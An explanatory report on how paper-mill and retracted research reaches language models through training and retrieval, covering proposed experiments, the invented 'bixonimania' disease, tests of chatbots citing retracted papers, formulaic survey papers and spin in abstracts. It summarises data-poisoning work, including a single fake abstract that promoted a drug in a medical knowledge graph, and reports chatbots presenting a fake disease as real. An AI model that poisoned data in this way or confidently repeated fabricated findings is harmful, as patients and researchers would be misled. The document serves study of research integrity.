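Researchers would also ask the model the same questions about findings from sound papers, matched to the mill's papers by journal, year, topic and number of citations. The answers would show how often the model accepts findings that it had a similar chance to learn. If it accepted the mill's claims just as often, its training would not have helped it reject them.

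Researchers can test whether a model has learned a claim without knowing whether the claim is false, but they need to know that to judge whether the model's answers are wrong. Laboratories rarely repeat the experiments in mill articles, so the best claims to use are those that somebody has tested again, like the one about SNHG1 and prostate cancer.

It also helps to know that a claim was in the training text. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) collected 141 claims from 91 papers that are in the open Dolma corpus and were later retracted. They screened their questions with a model they tested, so that model's high starting score does not measure how often it accepts such claims.

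### Tracing an answer to its source

Even a model that has learned the claim about gene A may have learned it from a sound paper. For a few models whose training text is public, a program can search for the source. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that compares the output of the Allen Institute's OLMo models with everything they were trained on. For the largest model, that was 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works as follows:

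1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training text.
2. It keeps the most distinctive ones, up to about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To measure this, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in a stretch, so long stretches with rare words rank highest.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It ranks the documents by how closely their words match the question and answer.

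The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the tool uses an index that already lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order, like a dictionary. With such a tool, the Queensland team could have searched for "vegetative electron microscopy" directly instead of inferring its source.

To test this for paper-mill articles, researchers could ask an OLMo model about little-studied genes, trace its answers to matching documents in the training data, and count how many of those a classifier had flagged as likely paper-mill products. They would need to compare that share with the share flagged among all training documents on the same genes. If 30% of the documents about a gene were flagged, it would be unremarkable for 30% of the matches to be flagged too. Nobody appears to have tried this.

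A match would still not prove that the model learned the claim from that document, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating matches as causes. Paper-mill templates make the source even harder to identify, because a sentence such as "silencing the gene inhibited the growth of cancer cells" may appear in hundreds of articles, both sound and fabricated, and the tool shows ten of them at random.

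OLMoTrace can also miss the real source if the model rewords it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code whose variables had been renamed. Each new name interrupted the word-for-word match. OLMoTrace worked well on pieces of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name, but it performed much worse than another method on pieces longer than 15 tokens. It would probably also have trouble finding the source of an answer that describes a mill's finding in new words.

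Influence functions, another approach, use the adjustments made in training to estimate how much each document changed a particular answer. This comes closer to measuring a cause and does not require matching words. But the calculations require too much computation for trillions of tokens, so researchers have used them mainly on a small scale.

### Training with and without paper-mill articles

The most direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training text includes paper-mill articles. *Language Model Behavior* describes an experiment based on the same principle, in which researchers removed the documents about a fact. No one appears to have published such an experiment with paper-mill articles.

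Simply deleting flagged articles would not be enough, because the second model would also have less text about cancer genes. Researchers would have to replace each one with an unflagged paper of similar length, from the same field and year. They would then train both models in the same way and ask them about claims from the mill articles and from sound papers that were in both sets of training text. The effect of the mill articles would be:

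effect = (M₁ − M₀) − (S₁ − S₀)

M is the share of mill claims that a model accepts, S is the share of sound claims it accepts, and 1 and 0 stand for training with and without the mill articles. Suppose the model trained with the mill articles accepts 60% of the mill claims and 50% of the sound ones, while the model trained without them accepts 52% and 49%. The effect is (60 − 52) − (50 − 49), or 7 percentage points. Subtracting the difference for sound claims removes any general change in how readily the models agree.

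Two models trained on the same text can score a few points apart because their weights start from different random numbers, so researchers would need several pairs of models. They would also need fairly large models, since small ones might show no effect where a commercial model would.

The result would also depend on how researchers choose which articles to remove. If they used the cancer classifier, they would leave the mill articles it misses in both sets of training text and remove the genuine papers it flags by mistake. Both errors would make the measured effect smaller than the real one. Retractions that mention a mill are more reliable, but there are far fewer of them, spread over many subjects. Some claims from the retracted articles would also remain in review articles and in papers that cite them.

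A cheaper experiment could start with a partly trained open model, as Chang and colleagues did with their invented passages. Researchers could train one copy further on mill articles and another on matched sound papers. The articles would have to be newer than the model's original training text, which might otherwise already include them. This would show whether a model can learn claims from real mill articles, but it could exaggerate how much of that learning would remain after full pretraining, because such gains fade with further training.

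All of these experiments require the training text, which outsiders do not have for commercial models. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) calls for developers to disclose the scientific text they use and to test whether their systems recognise retractions. The paper argues from rough estimates of bias in the literature and does not measure what a model has learned.

Researchers could use publication dates to test for this despite the secrecy. A model cannot have learned a claim from an article published after its training cutoff, so they could compare how often it accepts claims from mill articles published shortly before and shortly after that date. If the two groups covered similar genes and cancers and the model accepted the earlier claims more often, that would be evidence that it had learned some of them in training. Repeating the comparison with sound papers would show whether the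 model learned the mill's claims less readily than sound ones.

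## Does looking papers up while answering reduce the problem?

Many chatbots now search the web or a database of papers before they answer, which is called retrieval. Retrieval can correct an answer by finding a retraction notice that was missing from the model's training data. It can also introduce an error by finding a paper-mill article about a gene that the training data barely covered. In tests from 2025, search tools often cited retracted papers without a warning, although one tool improved sharply after its developers added retraction data. Such data do not cover mill articles that journals have not retracted.

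### How retrieval works

Suppose a user asks whether gene A promotes stomach cancer. A typical system works as follows:

1. The model turns the question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine ranks documents, or short passages from them, by how well they match the queries.
3. The system adds the best few passages to the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers.
4. The model writes an answer from the passages and from what its weights hold, often with links.

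Many search engines convert the question and each passage into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They then calculate a score:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the list for the question and d the list for the passage. The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, and the bottom line corrects for the size of the numbers. Real lists have hundreds of entries or more. In an example with two entries, if the question is (3, 1), a passage at (4, 1) scores 0.997 and one at (1, 3) scores 0.6.

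The formula measures how closely a passage resembles the question, not whether the passage is true. Chauhan argues that a question about a hypothesis tends to resemble abstracts that support the hypothesis more than reports of no effect, which may use different words. If so, paper-mill articles could rank especially high, because a title such as "Gene A promotes the growth of stomach cancer by regulating molecule C" almost repeats the user's question. Nobody appears to have measured this for mill articles, and search engines also use other signals, such as how often people cite or link to a page.

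### When the retraction notice reaches the prompt

A model can make good use of a correction that it can see. Gracia showed five models 59 pairs of passages from European Union law, each with the text as first published and the corrected text. Without labels, the models picked the corrected version 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. The four larger models mostly chose whichever passage came second. When each passage had a date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, those four chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time, and the smallest model did so 65% of the time.

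The labels made the task easy, and it involved legal corrections rather than retracted papers. But in the earlier test by Thelwall and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini also gave very low grades when its prompt contained a retraction notice. Getting the notice into the prompt is harder, because a database may have copied the abstract before the retraction, or the system may retrieve a paragraph from the paper's results section without the "retracted" banner on the first page.

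Even a tool that screened out every retracted paper could retrieve a retracted paper's claim from an unretracted paper that cites it. Gracia drew 400 retracted papers at random from the Retraction Watch database and looked them up in OpenAlex, an index of research. OpenAlex listed 397 of them, and later work had cited 212 of those (53%) at least a year after the retraction. Of the 24 citations that an AI model could check, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. Those 24 are only examples, because the check fell short of the standard Gracia had set for it.

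### An invented eye condition

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease to show her students how text from the internet reaches chatbots. The disease, which she called bixonimania, supposedly turned the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. Her team described it in blog posts and then in two preprints, which are papers posted online without peer review.

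| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | First blog post on the website Medium |
| April 2024 | Chatbots describe bixonimania as real |
| 26 April 2024 | First preprint goes online |
| 6 May 2024 | Second preprint goes online |
| 27 November 2024 | A journal article cites bixonimania |
| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts that article |
| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

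*Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), which the server took ten days to approve, contains jokes that a reader could hardly have missed. It reports that a program could recognise the disease with 92% accuracy, then calls this impressive "as this entire paper is made up". It gives the disease a prevalence of 1 in 90,000, credits funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery", and thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory on the USS Enterprise.

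The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial of blue light on "fifty made-up individuals". Those with types Q and Z supposedly reacted most, though the real skin-type scale runs from I to VI. Both papers give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser".

Chatbots repeated the invention anyway. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some questions named the disease, while others mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that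 the search chatbot Perplexity also repeated the invention, and that chatbots advised people to see an ophthalmologist.

Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*) that when she described only symptoms, the chatbots never suggested bixonimania first. They began with conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

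The disease then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients in India with dark circles around their eyes. One sentence in the discussion calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cites a source for it. The journal retracted the article 16 months later. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. This is plausible, but she did not measure it.

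### Did the chatbots search or remember?

Osmanovic Thunström planned the experiment expecting her text to reach models through training, since she knew that developers use web pages from Common Crawl. The earliest answers are very unlikely to have come about that way. Chatbots were describing bixonimania by the end of April 2024, at most six and a half weeks after the first blog post. Developers normally stop collecting pretraining text months before they release a model, to leave time to train it, teach it to answer questions and test it.

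There was also too little text about bixonimania for a model to learn the term in training. In the experiments described earlier, implanting a false fact typically took thousands of documents, and even a simple link between a phrase and gibberish took 250. In April 2024, bixonimania appeared in a few blog posts and, from the 26th, one preprint. A search engine can find a made-up word from a single page, because no unrelated pages match it. Copilot and Perplexity are both built around web search.

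*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a later experiment that supports this timing. Researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite, and four tools cited it within a week. The tools did not pick up most of the researchers' other topics, so a new page may not appear in an answer.

Some of the April answers may have involved neither search nor training. If a user asks whether sore eyes could be a sign of bixonimania, a model may answer as though the disease exists. Copilot could have made up its remark that the disease was intriguing and rare. But if a chatbot produced the name when the user had mentioned only symptoms, the name must have come from somewhere, and in April 2024 the most likely source was retrieval.

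The dates also limit what those answers show about scientific papers. Neither preprint was online before 26 April, so any earlier answer could draw only on the blog posts. Such an answer would be no evidence that an academic format had made the claim more convincing.

Answers from 2025 could have come from training, because the blog posts and preprints had been online long enough to enter the training text of newer models, and other pages may have repeated them. Osmanovic Thunström mentions both training and live internet access. Researchers could have told the two apart by asking the same model the same questions with search switched off. Several chatbots corrected their answers after news reports exposed the hoax in April 2026. News reports cannot change the weights of a finished model, so retrieval probably explains at least some of those corrections too, unless the companies intervened.

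Bixonimania resembles a paper-mill claim about a gene that no honest laboratory has studied, because no genuine research contradicts either one. But a real mill article contains no jokes and has usually passed a journal's peer review, so it would give a chatbot even fewer signs that it is fake.

### Tests with retracted papers

The broadest test of AI tools on retracted papers is Hammer (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. Hammer's team chose 15 retracted articles: the ten most cited of all time and the five most recently retracted as of 23 May 2025. They put five requests to each of nine tools for every article:

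1. Give an overview of publications on the article's keywords.
2. List relevant articles on those keywords.
3. Summarise the article, identified by title and authors.
4. State whether a journal has retracted it.
5. Explain why.

They made every request twice, and a tool got a pass for an article only if it handled all five correctly. The last three tools in the table are designed for research.

| Tool | Articles with all five correct (of 15) | Articles in overviews without a warning (of 15) | Requests where a repeat changed the mark (of 75) |
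|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

The test used only 15 articles, so the differences between the general chatbots mean little. ChatGPT 5 scored 53%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 75%, which includes the score of every other general chatbot except Copilot, at 27%. The gap between the general chatbots and the research tools is more convincing, because all three research tools scored zero. Hammer suggests that some of the research tools search their own fixed databases, which may lag behind new retractions.

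The overview column is harder to interpret because a tool could avoid a mark against it either by warning about the retracted article or by leaving it out, perhaps only because its search missed it. Copilot's low count might therefore reflect caution or a weak search. The team later checked how well the tools found sound articles from keywords, and the best result was about 90%, but that check used newer versions of the tools.

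The team scored strictly, counting an answer as wrong if it called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction. They used only free versions of the tools, between June and September 2025, and 13 of the 15 articles were medical. Several articles were famous, including Wakefield's vaccine study, and a tool that fails on that study is unlikely to do better on an obscure one.

Other researchers have tested whether retracted papers turn up in answers to ordinary scientific questions. An MIT Technology Review article, excerpted on the blog beSpacific, describes a 2025 study by Weikuan Gu and colleagues, who asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, about the content of 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Its answers referenced retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. Hammer cites the same study as finding unacknowledged references in more than 70% of prompts. Five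 of 21 is 24%, so one of the two accounts must be wrong.

In June 2025, the magazine asked four research tools questions based on the same papers. Elicit referenced five of the 21, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, and none mentioned a retraction. A high count partly reflects a good search engine, since the questions came from those papers, but the tools should have warned users about the retractions.

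Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources. When the magazine repeated its test in August, the tool cited only five of the 21 papers. This is the best evidence that retrieval can be made safer, but it comes from one tool and a small set of papers, and other changes to the tool may have contributed. The tool also still missed those five retractions, which were already public.

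Chatbots are bad at checking a list of references for retracted papers. In the 2025 study of Joachim Boldt's papers mentioned earlier, Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. It contained 50 of Boldt's retracted papers, 50 of his sound ones and 32 by other people called J. Boldt. At the average error rates Retraction Watch reports, a typical chatbot would find fewer than 25 of the retracted papers and wrongly flag about ten sound ones, so at least three in ten of its warnings would be false.

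Metze's team retested seven of the chatbots three months later and got different answers. Some chatbots now described papers as "worth double-checking", which leaves the user to check them. Looking papers up directly in a database is far more reliable. OpenAlex correctly marked 392 of Gracia's 397 retracted papers, so a search tool that looked up each paper there would rarely miss a recorded retraction.

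None of these studies compared the same model with search on and off, so they do not isolate the effect of search. The offline models Thelwall tested recognised only 12% to 18% of retractions. ChatGPT-4o did better in the stem-cell test by Yao and colleagues, mentioning the retraction in about 62% of the answers that used a retracted paper. But the two tests used different papers and questions, and ChatGPT may not have searched.

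### Models from late 2026

All of these results come from 2025 or earlier. Today's chatbots are much better at searching and at checking several sources before they answer, but nobody appears to have published a comparable test of them. In October 2026, McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT whether there was any trustworthy research on soy labels and taste (*When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, 2026). It recommended a paper by the former Cornell food researcher Brian Wansink as "the most directly relevant" and did not mention that the journal had retracted it in April 2017.

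That answer shows the failure still occurs, but not how often. A useful test would be to ask a current model the same questions with search on and off, and save the passages it retrieved. If the model failed to mention a retraction, researchers could then check whether those passages included a notice of it. Better retraction data would help only if they didn't.

### Articles that no journal has retracted

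A perfect retraction check would still leave most paper-mill articles in the search results, because journals have retracted only a small share of them. Let f again be the share of mill articles among the papers on a topic, and let r be the share of those mill articles that journals have retracted. If a tool removes every retracted mill article, the remaining share is:

f × (1 − r) / (1 − f × r)

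In the earlier example, a gene had two genuine papers and eight fabricated ones. If journals have retracted one of the eight, the check leaves seven mill articles out of nine papers, and the share falls only from 80% to 78%. A retraction rate of one in eight is a generous assumption, since the main estimate for cancer research was closer to one in 80.

The preprint *Bixonimania* was online for 23 months before the server withdrew it for "fabricated and non-authentic content". Until then, a retraction check would not have flagged it, even though the paper openly described its participants as made up.

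Retrieval also gives the model only a handful of papers. The next table is based on the assumption that a search returns five papers at random from those on a topic.

| Mill articles on the topic (f) | Chance that at least one of the five is a mill article | Chance that most of the five are |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 1% |
| 20% | 67% | 6% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% |
| 80% | More than 99% | 94% |

A model that compares its sources and follows the majority would do well on the first two rows. On the last row, it would usually repeat the mill's claim and could cite several journals in support. Real searches do not return papers at random, so the true chances would be higher if template titles match users' questions unusually well.

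The subjects most at risk may differ between retrieval and training. A false claim about an obscure gene may appear in too few articles for a model to learn it, but a search can find it even if it appears in just one. Search could then lead the model to give a confident answer with a link to a real journal, when it might otherwise have responded that it had little information about the gene. Retrieval is more likely to help with a well-studied drug such as aspirin, because most of the papers it finds will be sound.

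A search tool could look for other warnings, such as comments on PubPeer or an entry in the Problematic Paper Screener, but these too exist only for articles that somebody has noticed. For other articles, the tool would have to examine the paper itself, for example by having an AI agent check the paper's gene sequences and trace where its data came from.

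## Are answers about biomedicine skewed?

False papers skew an answer when most of them err in the same direction and there are too few sound papers to outweigh them. Suspected mill articles in cancer research nearly always report that a gene matters. A newer kind of formulaic paper, based on a public health survey, links some habit or blood measurement to a disease. The evidence that these papers lean towards positive findings is good, but their effect on models' answers is less certain, because the most relevant experiment tested how models read the abstracts of real clinical trials.

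### The cancer gene template

Of the 204 retracted cancer papers that Byrne and colleagues collected, 167 named a human gene in the title. In a typical paper of this type, the authors silence one gene in cancer cells and describe what happens to the cells. Byrne, Grima and colleagues (2019), in *The Possibility of Systematic Research Fraud Targeting Under-Studied Human Genes*, discuss 48 such papers with unusually similar wording and figures. The argument usually goes roughly as follows:

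1. Nobody has studied gene A in cancer B.
2. The authors silence the gene in one or two cell lines, and its activity falls.
3. The cells multiply more slowly and form fewer colonies.
4. More of the cells stop dividing or die.
5. In some papers, the cells also spread less, or tumours grow more slowly in mice.
6. In some papers, the levels of certain proteins change, which suggests that the gene acts through a particular pathway, a chain of molecules that carries a signal inside the cell.
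7. The authors conclude that gene A promotes cancer B and deserves further research.

Results this consistent are unusual in a real laboratory. If gene A does promote the cancer, and each of six independent tests has an 80% chance of showing it, all six will succeed only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). A mill can invent six successes as easily as one failure, and it has reason to, because its clients need published papers and journals prefer positive results. Honest authors sometimes leave out failed tests, so a perfect set of results does not prove fraud.

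The paper-mill template exaggerates how much a gene matters, whichever way the gene is supposed to act. A mill can report that a molecule suppresses tumours as easily as that it promotes them, even when it has no effect on them.

Papers on a gene called TPD52L2 show how the template can be reused for different cancers. Researchers had published about one paper a year on the gene since 1998. Then five appeared in less than a year, on breast, stomach, brain, liver and mouth cancer, followed by a sixth on lung cancer. The first five had very similar figures in the same order, and one of them used the same piece of RNA both to silence the gene and as the control that should have had no effect. Journals had retracted five of the six papers by 2019. According to one retraction notice, a biotechnology company had done the experiments.

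The papers in such a series have different authors, so they look like independent confirmation. Park, West and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences*, searched for papers of this type on 17 genes and found 174, with a median of eight per gene. The papers on a single gene covered between 3 and 11 types of cancer, and the papers in every series reported that the gene helped cause those cancers. The researchers chose most of the genes because suspicious papers about them had already appeared, so such papers may be less common for other genes.

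In their larger search, Park and colleagues found 712 papers with wrong gene sequences. The main protein-coding genes in those papers had a median of 167 papers in PubMed, compared with 31 for a randomly chosen gene. Some were famous cancer genes, such as EGFR and PTEN. These results did not support the earlier suspicion of Byrne's team that mills preferred little-studied genes because few reviewers would know enough to object. The comparison did not include non-coding RNAs.

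But even a fairly well-known gene can have few papers on its role in a particular disease. If 167 papers on a gene are spread evenly over 20 diseases, each disease has about eight. For an answer about a gene and a disease, the share of mill articles that matters is therefore the share among papers on both.

### Formulaic papers from a health survey

Formulaic papers can come from real data as well as from fabricated experiments. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) examines and interviews about 10,000 people in the United States every two years. Anyone can download the data and use free software to extract and analyse them. An author can pick a disease and a possible risk factor, test whether they occur together, and then repeat this with another pair.

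*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers in 147 journals that each used NHANES to propose a link between one factor and one health condition.

| Year | Papers found |
|---|---|
| 2014 to 2021 | About 4 a year |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, up to 9 October | 190 |

Honest researchers can use the same software and the same simple method, so none of this proves that mills wrote the papers. But mills have an obvious reason to use them, and the rise was much steeper than the general growth in research on health data. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, mention reports that similar manuscripts had overwhelmed some journals.

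The papers' most basic fault is treating complicated diseases as though one factor could explain them. Depression alone was the subject of 28 papers, which linked it to vitamin C, muscle mass, blood cadmium and an overactive bladder, among other things. The analyses typically adjusted for age, sex and smoking. But people in poor health often eat badly and exercise less, so many factors will correlate with depression without causing it.

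Another fault is that the authors did not allow for the number of tests. A result usually counts as statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which means that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 5% of the time. If researchers test enough factors, some will pass by luck. Suchak and colleagues therefore adjusted the 28 depression results with the Benjamini–Yekutieli method:

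adjusted p = p × m × c / rank

Here m is the number of tests (28), the p-values are ranked from smallest to largest, and c is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28, or about 3.93. The 13th smallest p-value, 0.002, became 0.017 and stayed significant. The next two, both 0.008, became 0.059 and were no longer significant. This left 13 of the 28 links significant.

That number depends heavily on the method. All 28 links would have remained significant under the more common Benjamini–Hochberg method, which leaves out c, because the largest p-value was 0.044. Neither method can correct for tests that nobody published. The latest NHANES survey has more than 700 variables. If none of them were related to depression, testing all 700 would still produce about 35 significant results. The resulting papers would add those 35 apparent links to a model's training data, but little or nothing about the other 665 variables.

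Some authors also used only part of the data. Of 14 papers on a measure of inflammation, ten left out some of the available years. Two of them tested its link with diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data were available from 1999 to 2020. There can be good reasons to leave out years, but choosing which years to include also gives authors more chances to find a statistically significant result.

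These papers use real, public survey data, so other researchers can repeat the analysis with every year included. This is not possible for the cancer-template papers, which report experiments that never took place.

### Twelve papers or four thousand

Suppose 12 papers have examined whether a certain gene promotes stomach cancer. A paper mill produced seven of them, and all seven report that it does. Of the five genuine papers, two report an effect and three do not. The share of papers reporting an effect is therefore 75% in the whole set, compared with 40% among the genuine papers.

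The effect is larger still for a reader who treats each paper as separate evidence. Suppose an honest study reports an effect 80% of the time if the gene really promotes the cancer, and 30% of the time if it does not. Each positive paper then multiplies the odds that the gene promotes the cancer by 0.8/0.3, or 8/3. Each paper reporting no effect multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or 2/7. Starting from even odds, the results are:

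- honest papers only: (8/3)² × (2/7)³ = 0.17, a probability of 14%
- all 12 papers: (8/3)⁹ × (2/7)³ = 159, a probability of 99%

The seven fabricated papers make a doubtful claim seem nearly certain. A more suspicious reader might assume that half the papers on the gene come from mills and that mills always report an effect. Each positive paper would then multiply the odds by only 0.9/0.65, or 1.38, and the probability that the claim is true would be 30%. The three papers reporting no effect would still count fully, because a mill would not have produced them.

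Now take a gene with 4,000 honest papers on the same question, again 40% positive.

| Papers on the gene | Positive | No effect | Share positive | Probability if the reader trusts every paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 honest | 2 | 3 | 40% | 14% |
| 5 honest, 7 fabricated | 9 | 3 | 75% | 99% |
| 4,000 honest | 1,600 | 2,400 | 40% | Almost zero |
| 4,000 honest, 7 fabricated | 1,607 | 2,400 | 40.1% | Almost zero |

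Making the literature on this gene 75% positive would take 5,600 fabricated papers. Mills write about famous genes, so there are probably more than seven such papers. But even if mill articles made up 10% of the papers on this gene, the positive share would rise only to 46%.

A language model does not carry out this calculation, and real papers rarely all address the same question. But a chatbot that found the 12 papers on the first gene could accurately report that nine studies by different teams supported the link, and its answer would still be misleading.

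### Reviews, databases and knowledge graphs

False findings also reach training text through documents that paper mills didn't write. An honest author may paraphrase a mill's claim in a review article in a respected journal. A program that looks for the style of paper mills would probably not flag the review.

The spread of retracted results into later research has been measured most thoroughly for clinical trials. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, started with 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 systematic reviews, which collect the studies on a question, that had included results from them. About 38% of these reviews came out after at least one of their trials had been retracted.

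The researchers excluded the retracted trials and repeated 3,902 meta-analyses from the reviews. The combined effect changed direction in 8.4% of them, and 16.0% gained or lost statistical significance. One meta-analysis of 19 trials had found nausea to be 36% more common with the drug droperidol than with granisetron. Without the retracted trials, only three remained, and they showed no clear difference.

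Some of these changes would have happened even if the retracted trials had been sound, because a meta-analysis with fewer trials is less certain. The proportions were almost the same, at 8.0% and 16.0%, where journals had retracted the trials for reasons other than data problems. Removing sound trials of similar size would give a baseline. Meta-analyses of a few trials changed most often, which fits the example of the two genes.

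The study is only partly about paper mills, since the retraction records linked 172 of the 1,330 trials to them. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* (2025) notes that mill articles have turned up in systematic reviews of stroke treatments.

False results can influence medical advice. Xu and colleagues found 68 reviews whose conclusions changed substantially when the retracted trials were removed, and 157 guideline documents that had used those reviews. Some guidelines may have used other parts of the reviews, so their advice was not necessarily wrong. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) cites an estimate that only 5% of systematic reviews are corrected after a retraction.

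Findings about genes are more likely to spread through databases. Many databases use software to collect statements from papers, such as which RNA acts on which gene. Park and colleagues searched five of these databases for the 712 problem papers they had identified and found between 1 and 207 in each, with the most in databases of microRNAs. They had screened only a small part of the literature, so the real numbers are probably higher.

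A knowledge graph stores such statements as a network. Each gene, drug or disease is a point, and each link records a relationship, such as "gene A promotes stomach cancer". Software uses the pattern of links to predict new ones. It might suggest a drug for stomach cancer because the drug acts on gene A, even though nobody has tested the drug against that cancer. If a developer turned the graph into training questions, or let a chatbot look things up in it, the model might receive the link and the prediction without the paper they were based on.

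Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024), built a graph from 3.8 million papers and tested the effect of adding a single fake abstract designed to promote a drug. In many cases, the drug rose sharply in the graph's ranking of drugs relevant to a disease. Rare and new drugs were the easiest to promote. The effect was smaller in larger and more varied graphs, and in graphs built from peer-reviewed papers rather than preprints. A strict filter for suspicious links also reduced it.

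Yang and colleagues designed their abstracts to have as much effect as possible, which a mill has no reason to do. They also measured rankings in a graph, not answers from a chatbot. But the experiment shows how a graph could spread a claim that appears too rarely for a model to learn in pretraining.

### Do models believe what an abstract concludes?

A skewed literature would matter less if models critically evaluated authors' conclusions. Researchers have tested whether they do by using spin, wording that makes a treatment sound better than the results justify. For example, a report of a trial that found no significant benefit might emphasise a minor favourable result.

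Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, gave 22 language models 30 pairs of abstracts about cancer trials that had found no significant benefit on their main measure. One abstract in each pair contained spin, which researchers in an earlier study had removed from the other. Both used names such as "treatment A", so the models could not easily draw on what they had learned about the drug. The models rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

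On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin. For the cancer specialists in the earlier study, the difference was 0.71. The models could often recognise spin when asked. Their average accuracy was 67% (guessing would give 50%), and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 97%. But even the models that were good at recognising spin gave higher ratings to the abstracts that contained it.

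The researchers then tried to reduce the effect by changing the prompt.

| What the model received | Average increase in rating due to spin |
|---|---|
| The abstract alone | 3.38 |
| The abstract and the model's own earlier verdict on whether it had spin | 2.59 |
| The abstract and the correct verdict | 1.94 |
| An instruction to check for spin first, then rate the treatment | 1.14 |

In one example, GPT-4o Mini gave a treatment 7 points with spin and 3 without. When it had to check for spin first, the scores were 4 with spin and 2 without.

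Spin also carried over into summaries. The models rewrote the abstracts in plain language, and three of them then rated the treatments from the summaries alone. Their ratings were still 2.47 to 4.32 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. No people rated the summaries, so it is unclear how much they would mislead a patient.

Thirty pairs is a small sample, but Yun and colleagues found a similar effect with 150 abstracts from other areas of medicine. The average increase there was smaller, at 1.99 points, perhaps because GPT-4o had written the versions without spin. The edited cancer abstracts also differed in more than tone, since some stated outright that the treatment was no more effective, which gave the models clearer information. All 22 models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

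The study tested how models respond to text in a prompt, so it applies most directly to chatbots that look up papers. It does not show what a model learns from the same text in pretraining. Its results are consistent with the earlier finding that GPT-4o-mini accepted many claims from retracted papers.

Checking for spin would probably help less with a paper-mill article. A careful reader can detect spin because the conclusion does not match the numbers in the abstract. A mill can invent numbers that match its conclusion, so a model could find no spin in the article and still repeat a false finding.

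### Which questions are most exposed

The table ranks some typical questions by how much paper-mill articles are likely to affect the answers. The ranking is inferred from evidence about the literature and from how models learn, not from a test of model answers.

| Question | Likely exposure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which new biomarkers look promising for liver cancer? | High | The question favours molecules with inflated support |
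| Does a certain microRNA promote stomach cancer? | High | There are few sound papers, and false ones tend to agree |
| Is a certain blood measurement linked to depression? | Fairly high | Many papers use the same survey, and few report finding no link |
| Does a rarely tested treatment work? | Medium | One false trial can change a small meta-analysis |
| What does the gene EGFR do in lung cancer? | Low for the main facts | Many sound papers outweigh the false ones |
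| What is the standard treatment for high blood pressure? | Low | Large trials, guidelines and textbooks agree |

A biomarker is a measurable sign, such as a protein in the blood, that helps doctors diagnose a disease or predict its course. Answers about new biomarkers are especially easy for paper mills to skew because they are meant to name the molecules with the most support. Suppose 1,000 genes have five genuine papers each, and mills have added seven positive papers to 50 of the genes. A list ranked by the number of positive papers would start with those 50 genes, 5% of the total, because each has at least seven positive papers and no other gene has more than five.

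The type of cancer also matters, since the classifier built by Scancar and colleagues flagged about a fifth of papers on stomach, bone and liver cancer. For the most obscure molecules, the danger comes more from search than from training.

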